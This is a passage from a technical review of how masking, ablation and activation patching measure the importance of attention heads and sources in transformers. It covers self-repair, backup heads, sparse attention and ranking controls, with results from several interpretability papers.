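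| Connections masked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images to every position | 56% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to all text | 47% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to the answer position | 3% | 2% |
| All earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

Most of the irrelevant images' influence reaches the answer position through other text tokens, such as the question. Masking the images only from the answer position would therefore suggest that they hardly matter. Masking them from all text in all 28 layers repaired 57% of the errors, so the nine middle layers account for most of the effect.

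The choice of layers can hide a source in the same way. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to convert a number into another base and report one requested digit. They masked the token that specifies which digit to report only from the positions where the model writes the answer. They then extended the mask layer by layer in both directions.

| Layers masked, from the first | Accuracy | Layers masked, from the last | Accuracy |
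|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% | 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% | 1–9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% | All | 32.1% |

Accuracy drops sharply once layer 1 is masked, whether the sweep masks layers from the first upward or from the last downward. With layers 0 and 1 masked, the model still gets 73% right, so later layers can partly make up for the loss. With layers 2 to 9 masked, it gets 91% right, so the early layers are nearly enough without them. The early and late reads behave partly like an OR, in that either can partly substitute for the other, and one sweep alone would not have fully shown this.

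Darade and Thorat also replaced this token's keys and values, as seen from the answer positions, with those from another prompt. This tests what the token supplies, not just whether the answers depend on it. When the prompts differed only in the number or only in the base, every answer stayed the same. When they differed only in the requested digit, 99.8% of answers switched to the other prompt's answer. Linear readouts at the token's position could recover quantities that depended on all three inputs, but the answer positions used only the requested digit from it.

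### How many sources language models need

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, applied cumulative removal to whole language models. At every reading position in every head and layer, they kept the N sources with the largest weights and deleted the rest, without rescaling. They selected the sources from the current activations, so deletions in earlier layers could affect which sources were kept in later ones. They searched for the smallest N that kept the average loss within a set margin of the full model's loss.

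This count measures how much the model's predictions depend on the discarded sources, unlike the effective number of sources, which depends only on the weights. Here are the results for nine models on web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens:

| Model | Loss within 5%, ranked by weight | Loss within 5%, ranked by contribution size | Loss within 1%, ranked by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 | 11 | – |
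| Mistral-7B | 14 | 14 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 16 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18 | 17 | 61 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 32 | 31 | 105 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 31 | 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 39 | 41 | 99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85 | 60 | 191 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 227 | 283 |

Most models need only a few dozen sources per head to stay within 5%, but for most of them, staying within 1% takes roughly two to four times as many. Random sets of the same size did far more damage, so the attention weights do identify useful sources. Ranking by contribution size instead made a clear difference only in Llama-2-7B. Ranking by weight keeps as much attention as possible, and ranking by size minimises the total length of the discarded contributions. Neither is guaranteed to be the best ranking, because the discarded contributions may cancel or all point the same way.

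A single N for the whole model can also misrepresent the typical head. In Gemma-7B, Mudarisov and colleagues restricted one layer at a time to 128 sources. Restricting the first layer raised the loss by 70.9%, and restricting just one of its heads, on a smaller sample, raised it by 62.1%. A few very sensitive heads could therefore account for much of the 226, while most others need far fewer sources. In Mistral-7B, restricting any one of the tested layers to eight sources raised the loss by at most 0.33%.

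### Growth with context

Longer texts require more sources. Mudarisov and colleagues gave models different amounts of preceding text but always scored the same final 128 tokens. These are the numbers of sources needed to stay within 5% on web text:

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |

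The figures for 1,024 tokens are higher than in the previous table, which also included early tokens with few sources to read. With eight times as much text, the models needed about five to seven times as many sources, so the share of the text they needed fell slightly. The full models also predicted better with more text, which makes a 5% margin stricter in absolute terms. Using a fixed absolute margin instead made little difference. Llama-3-8B, for example, still went from 10 sources to 54.

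Extra text can contain more useful information, so this growth alone doesn't show that useful sources become harder to pick out. The team also tested questions that depend on one supporting fact, and surrounded that fact with up to 4,000 tokens of background. Llama-3-8B needed 32 sources without the background and 316 with it to keep the loss on the answer within 0.1 nats of the full model's. The number rose from 64 to 760 for Gemma-7B, but only from 32 to 64 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

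Across four models, about 50 times as many background tokens ranked above the supporting fact. The chance that a given background token outranked a token of the fact fell from about 0.45 to 0.2, but there were about 110 times as many background tokens. A rule that kept only the first token and the most recent ones failed in Qwen-2.5-7B at every size up to 256, with or without background, so the model depends on which sources are kept and not just on how many.

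Another possible reason for the growth, besides competition, is that deletion lowers the total weight, and keeping most of that weight takes more sources in a longer text. For example, if attention scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, keeping 95% of the weight in a long text takes about 36% of the sources, or about 370 of 1,024 and 740 of 2,048. This holds even if every source carries the same information.

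### From 226 sources to 7

To test how much the lost weight matters, Mudarisov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the kept weights rescaled to sum to one, which is equivalent to masking the rest. They compared the numbers of sources needed to stay within 5% on web text, ranking by weight:

| Model | Deletion | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
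| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

They couldn't confirm that both versions used exactly the same passages, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 226 to 7.

The formulas suggest why the drop can be so large. Let S be the discarded sources. Deletion changes the output by −m vS, and masking changes it by m(vR − vS). If the discarded and kept sources have similar average values, masking barely changes the output, even when m is large. In the extreme case of the constant head, if the task needs an output of at least 1.5, deletion has to keep 75 of the head's 100 sources, but masking needs to keep only one.

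Gemma-7B's 226 is therefore weak evidence that the model retrieves 226 separate pieces of information. Much of what the deleted sources supplied was probably a component that the kept sources also had, and the model depended on that component being at its usual strength. This could also explain the sensitive head in the first layer, although the team didn't test that head with rescaled weights.

Rescaling also removed most of the increase in the number of sources needed when background text was added. On the questions with one supporting fact, Gemma-7B needed 32 sources both with no background and with 4,000 tokens of it, and Qwen-2.5-7B needed 16 in both cases. Mistral-7B went from 8 to 16. With a looser margin of 0.2 nats, however, the number for Gemma-7B still rose from 8 to 32.

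Masking doesn't always disturb the output less. When the team ranked Mistral-7B's sources by contribution size and allowed a 10% margin, rescaling raised the number of sources needed from 9 to 11. This can happen under the formulas whenever the kept and discarded averages differ enough. However, the formulas describe only one head with fixed inputs, while the experiment changed every layer at once.

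### Keeping only the sources that a hypothesis predicts

An experimenter can also keep only the sources that an explanation of the head predicts should matter, instead of ranking sources by weight. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues did this in *Copy Suppression* (2023) for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object task. They proposed that the head's main role on any text is to stop the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

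They tested two parts of this explanation by splitting the head's output into contributions from each source token. To test where the head reads, they kept the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point and replaced the rest with averages. To test what the head writes, they reduced each contribution to the component that lowers the logit of its own source token.

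As a baseline, they replaced the head's entire direct effect on the output with its average and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They scored each restricted version by how much of this damage it avoided:

| What remains of the head | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|
| Only the 5% most predicted sources | 95.2% |
| Only the suppression of each source's own token | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |

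In the 1% of cases where replacing the whole head did the most damage, the doubly restricted version kept 88.1% of the effect.

This test avoids the circularity of ranking sources by projection, because it selects them by the model's predictions instead of their measured effect. But the other 95% of sources still supply their average contributions, so the result shows only that variation in those contributions matters little. Deleting them could have done more damage.

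The same test would give a very different result for a diffuse head, such as the content-averaging head. If an experimenter kept five of its helpful sources and set the other 95 to their average value over both prompts, which is 0, the output would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. No choice of five sources could keep more than a tenth of the head's effect.

### Whether broad attention is needed at all

Removing sources from a finished model shows what that model depends on, but a model trained to attend narrowly might perform just as well. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tested this by training existing models further. They gave every connection between a reading position and a source a binary gate that multiplies the ordinary softmax weight. The remaining weights aren't rescaled, so closing a gate simply deletes that source's contribution.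 Training then minimised the number of open gates while keeping the loss near a target just above the original model's loss.

| Model | Text length | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target, and OLMo-7B largely kept its benchmark scores. In GPT-2, a head reads from far less than one source per position on average, so at most positions it reads nothing. Task circuits also shrank, with up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

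Models can therefore reach nearly the same average loss without broad attention, at least on texts this short. But the original models may still have relied on it, because the extra training changed their weights as well as their gates. Draye and colleagues note that strictly limiting the number of sources after training breaks performance. Consistent with this, Mudarisov and colleagues found that, without retraining, every model they tested on passages of 1,024 tokens needed at least 11 sources per head to stay within 5% under deletion.

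A model can also use many tokens even if each head has only a few connections. Over several layers, heads that each read from a few positions can gather information from much of a text, because each position passes on what it has already collected. A model could then compute an average over the whole text without any head that spreads its attention widely.

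## Which heads appear necessary under each choice

A head's measured importance depends on the test, even when every quantity inside the head is known. The table shows how far each example head's output falls on the clean prompt. The averages come from equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, and the last column shows the drop from deleting the source with the largest positive contribution.

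| Head | Zero | Mean | Output patch | Pattern patch | Value patch | Average pattern | Largest single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Content-averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Reweighting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The constant head ranks first under zero ablation and last under mean ablation. The content-averaging head appears unnecessary under a pattern patch, and the reweighting head appears unnecessary under a value patch, although patching either head's output causes a drop of 1. The selector appears necessary in every test except the value patch.

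Which heads appear necessary also depends on the cut-off for calling a head important. With a cut-off of 0.75, three of the heads would count as important under output patching, but only the selector would under mean ablation.

### Replacements as doses

For three of the heads, an output patch has twice the effect of mean ablation because it inserts the opposite signal instead of a neutral one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If a component has the value a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, replacing it with v is a dose of

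λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

On the dose scale, a head's clean output is 1, its corrupted output is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. For the content-averaging head, zero and mean ablation are both doses of 0, and an output patch is a dose of −1. If the same head also wrote a constant 2, its clean and corrupted outputs would be 2.5 and 1.5. Mean ablation would still be a dose of 0, but zero ablation would be a dose of −4, well beyond the corrupted value. The dose is undefined for the constant head because its clean and corrupted outputs are equal.

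On real data, the dose varies between prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean ablation is neutral only on average, and that pairs with a small contrast get a large dose.

### Two heads that do the same job

The table covers the case where a head's output feeds directly into the answer. Suppose instead that two content-averaging heads, A and B, read the same sources, and a later feed-forward layer passes on only the larger of their outputs.

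| Heads removed | Fall under zero or mean ablation | Fall under an output patch |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 |

The heads form an OR, so replacing just one of them has no effect under any of these methods. Removing A changes nothing while B is in place, but causes a drop of 0.5 under mean ablation once B is also removed. If the later layer added the two outputs instead, the effect of removing both heads would equal the sum of the effects of removing each one.

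Diffuse heads are plausible candidates for this kind of duplication because two heads in the same layer with nearly uniform patterns receive almost the same average of the residual stream. They differ only in what they extract from it.

### Self-repair

Neither A nor B changes when the other is removed, but in real models, removing a head often changes what later components output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much these changes make up for the missing head. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in this direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

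One study resample-ablated heads one at a time in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, on ordinary text. It used a million tokens for most of the models and looked closely at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

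Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

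Rescaling also depends on the replacement. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head supported that token. A diffuse head with a large constant output is probably especially prone to this.

Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt.

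Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches can often tolerate self-repair, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and still rank highest even if their effects shrink. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, and a diffuse head that shares its function with several others is likely to be one of them.

### Backups or standing counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. On their account, some later components always oppose the signal, and removing the signal also removes their opposition, without anything in the model reacting to the damage.

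They tested the idea on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. The team set these neurons to a range of doses and measured the contribution E of later components at each one. Between the clean and the opposite value, the contribution was close to a straight line:

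E(λ) = own + γλ.

A counterweight is a component with a negative slope γ, meaning that it contributes more as the signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the team weakened the signal and then reversed it. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the doses in between, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

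Several doses are necessary because a single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. The main experiments cover one task and a single answer position, and the team chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The share of counterweights therefore doesn't estimate how common they are in models generally. The account also extended to attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, where seven of the ten heads the team could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

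Both accounts imply that the effect of removing one head can understate its contribution. They differ on whether an experimenter could have identified the compensating components in the intact model.

### Removing heads one at a time and together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that become important only after other heads are removed. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight backup heads documented by Wang and colleagues compensated. The effect of removing the name movers and the backups together was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

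The method measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by the increase. In the earlier example, B's effect would grow from 0 to 0.5 after A was removed. The team scored each ranking by the chance that it places a known backup above another head, so random guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.60. Ranking by the effect after removing the name movers scored only 0.76, because it also ranks highly the heads that already mattered before the removal. Ranking by the increase scored 0.94.

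To check that these heads cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the eight known backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. They also repeated the ranking with LayerNorm's scale frozen, and the score rose to 0.98, so rescaling does not explain the result.

An effect from removing a group of heads does not establish that the heads are redundant, because one head may cause most of it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines vision-language models given images that conflict with what the models already know. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, but 85.5% of those answers did not change when any single head was removed. In the three-billion-parameter PaliGemma, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

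Removing a single head still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7. If an answer leads by 4 and each of 21 heads adds 0.5 to that lead, removing all 21 changes the answer but removing any one does not. This happens even though no head duplicates or compensates for another. The percentages therefore reflect both true redundancy and the effect of counting only changed answers.

Removing two sets of heads together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads into communities and mean-ablates the one that contains many of the induction heads. Removing the five heads with the strongest induction patterns eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain on repeated text, depending on the model. In the four models where removing these five alone mattered, the effect of removing them plus the effect of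 removing the rest of the community was well over the effect of removing both. This would happen if the two parts worked in series, as in an AND.

In a model with many heads, many different sets of heads may be able to do the task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave each head in four Llama models a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to keep performance high while closing as many as possible. They repeated this from ten random starting points. On syntax questions, about 70% of heads helped in at least one run, but fewer than 2% helped in all ten. The set of useful heads varied less on mathematics, where 18–38% helped in all ten runs. In the example of A and B, one run could keep A and another could keep B, and both results would be valid.

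### Patching and ablation in TabPFN

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* compares patching and ablation in a model with 18 layers of three heads each. In the simpler of its two tasks, the model predicts y = ab + c from tabular examples. The experimenters patched by shifting the inputs and restoring one head's clean output, and ablated by removing a head's output on ordinary inputs. The table gives the largest effect for each head number, in standard deviations, and the layer where it occurred.

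| Head number | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

The three heads look about equally important under patching. Under ablation, head 2 has about five times the effect of the others, and its effect peaks at layer 0 instead of layer 6. The paper describes this as one head that is most necessary at layer 0 and most restorable at layer 6. But heads in different layers normally have separate weights, even if they share a number, so the two tests more likely picked out two different heads. This is unsurprising because patching restores only what the shift in the inputs changed, while ablation also removes whatever a head writes about the other inputs.

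Heads 0 and 1 attend broadly in most layers and have small ablation effects throughout, but this is weak evidence that broad heads are unnecessary, because the input on this task has only four blocks. The heads' normalised entropy is above 0.6, which is equivalent to an even spread over 2.3 or more of those blocks.

The other task asks for the square of the sum of 50 features. Restoring any single block of features recovered almost nothing, as expected when the total depends on all of them. Restoring a whole head sometimes moved the prediction further from the clean answer. At the layers where patching heads 1 and 2 had the largest effects, it did so by 25.5% and 18.5% of the original gap. A restored output can evidently conflict with the corrupted activations around it.

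### Heads that link words to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small transformers on transcripts of speech to children. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. After a description that mentions a horse, for example, the model should assign a higher probability to the spoken token for "horse".

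They sorted heads by saliency, which is each attention weight multiplied by its estimated effect on the loss. A "gather" head has at least 30% of its saliency going from earlier tokens to the scene word. An "aggregate" head has at least 30% going from the scene word to the position that predicts the spoken word. They then zeroed these heads' outputs and measured surprisal, the negative log probability of the right word. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random heads in the same layers.

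| Heads zeroed after 20,000 training steps | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate (6.7 on average) | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Gather (5.8 on average) | 4.69 | 4.79 |

With no heads removed, surprisal was 4.77. Zeroing the aggregate heads raised it enough to cut the right word's probability by more than half, while zeroing the gather heads did no harm. Wu, Ma and colleagues suggest that the short test prompts contain little for the gather heads to collect. Alternatively, other heads may take over when the gather heads are zeroed. Removing gather heads together with likely substitutes could test this.

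Mean ablation would show how much of the aggregate heads' effect depends on the particular scene. Their average output over prompts about many different objects could still give later layers the information that a familiar noun is coming, but not which one. If surprisal rose as much as under zero ablation, the heads would matter mainly for identifying the object. A small rise would suggest that the model depends mostly on their average output.

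Patching attention patterns would distinguish finding the scene word from reading it. The study already uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the scene word, such as "book" and "toy". If the heads attend to the same position in both prompts, swapping their patterns should have little effect, while swapping their values should make the other prompt's word more likely. That result would resemble the one for the greater-than circuit.

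The selection rule limits what the study can show about diffuse heads. A head that gathers evenly from 100 tokens would rarely have 30% of its saliency on any one token, so it would count as neither type. The rule also uses an estimate of each weight's effect on the loss, and the team removed heads in the same contexts it used to select them, so the selected heads have some built-in advantage over random ones.

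### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used separate scores for what a head represents and what it does. Their task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. In 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they gave every head three scores:

- The brain score compares a head's outputs across eight patterns with electrical recordings from people solving the same patterns.
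- The concept score measures whether a head's outputs group items by pattern, regardless of language and answer format.
- The patching score estimates how much a head's average clean output would raise the right answer's probability in a corrupted prompt.

The brain and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. The team then zeroed heads cumulatively, from the top of each ranking down, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing random heads.

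| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% |

One group of heads attended to the symbol that appears only once in a pattern, as people also tend to do. Removing these "novelty" heads did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, zeroing 800 of them lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while zeroing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. A large random set does damage because it includes some critical heads. In this model, removing the top 125 heads by patching score pushed accuracy below chance, and 800 heads drawn at random from 5,120 would include about 20 of those.

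The layer matters a lot, as a smaller experiment in the same model shows. Removing 130 "repetition" heads, which attend to repeated symbols, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15. In the cumulative test, which ignored layers, novelty heads had been the less damaging of the two groups to remove. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls would help, and that small effects under zero ablation may reflect overlap with other heads.

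### Controls for a ranking

Random heads are a useful comparison only if they match the selected heads in number and depth. Even then, how the experimenter draws them can change the conclusion. In one model in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing the whole induction community destroyed 97.1% of the gain on repeated text. Removing a layer-matched control set destroyed 90.5%, and removing a size-matched one destroyed only 2.9%. The layer-matched set shared 222 heads with the community, so removing it partly repeated the same intervention. The size-matched set contained only heads outside the community but did not control for depth.

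Diffuse heads are common in early layers, so a random set of heads used for comparison should ideally match them in both attention entropy and depth, to avoid confusing the effects of the two.

Gong and colleagues also tested other heads whose removal does similar damage. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, effect on the task and overall change to the output. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, the ranking of backups scored only 0.40 on average. The backups' growing importance therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the removal disrupts the model.

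Without such controls, a change in score is hard to interpret. Park and colleagues zeroed three different groups of heads in their seven-billion-parameter model. Each time, its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 40.0 to between 50.0 and 53.3, a gain of three or four problems. By contrast, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* includes a random control that supports its selection. Zeroing five random heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 6.0 points, while zeroing the five selected heads lowered it by 40.6.

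Selecting the head with the largest measured effect also tends to overstate that effect. If 144 heads have no effect and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured effect will still be about 0.26. Measuring the selected head again on held-out prompts removes this bias. Gong and colleagues chose their comparison sets on one group of prompts and tested them on another. Pinier and colleagues computed patching scores on open-ended questions and ablated heads on multiple-choice ones, which also tests whether a ranking holds when the format changes.

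Another check is whether different replacements give the same result, particularly since a head in Gemma-2-2B was the most important under zero ablation but appeared unhelpful under mean ablation. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between prompts, although the effect sizes differed. That test compared 24 large groups of components, so it provides little evidence about individual heads.

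Rankings may also agree only at the top. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found that their gradient-based patching scores and actual patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. A diffuse head with a modest effect could easily fall where the two rankings disagree.
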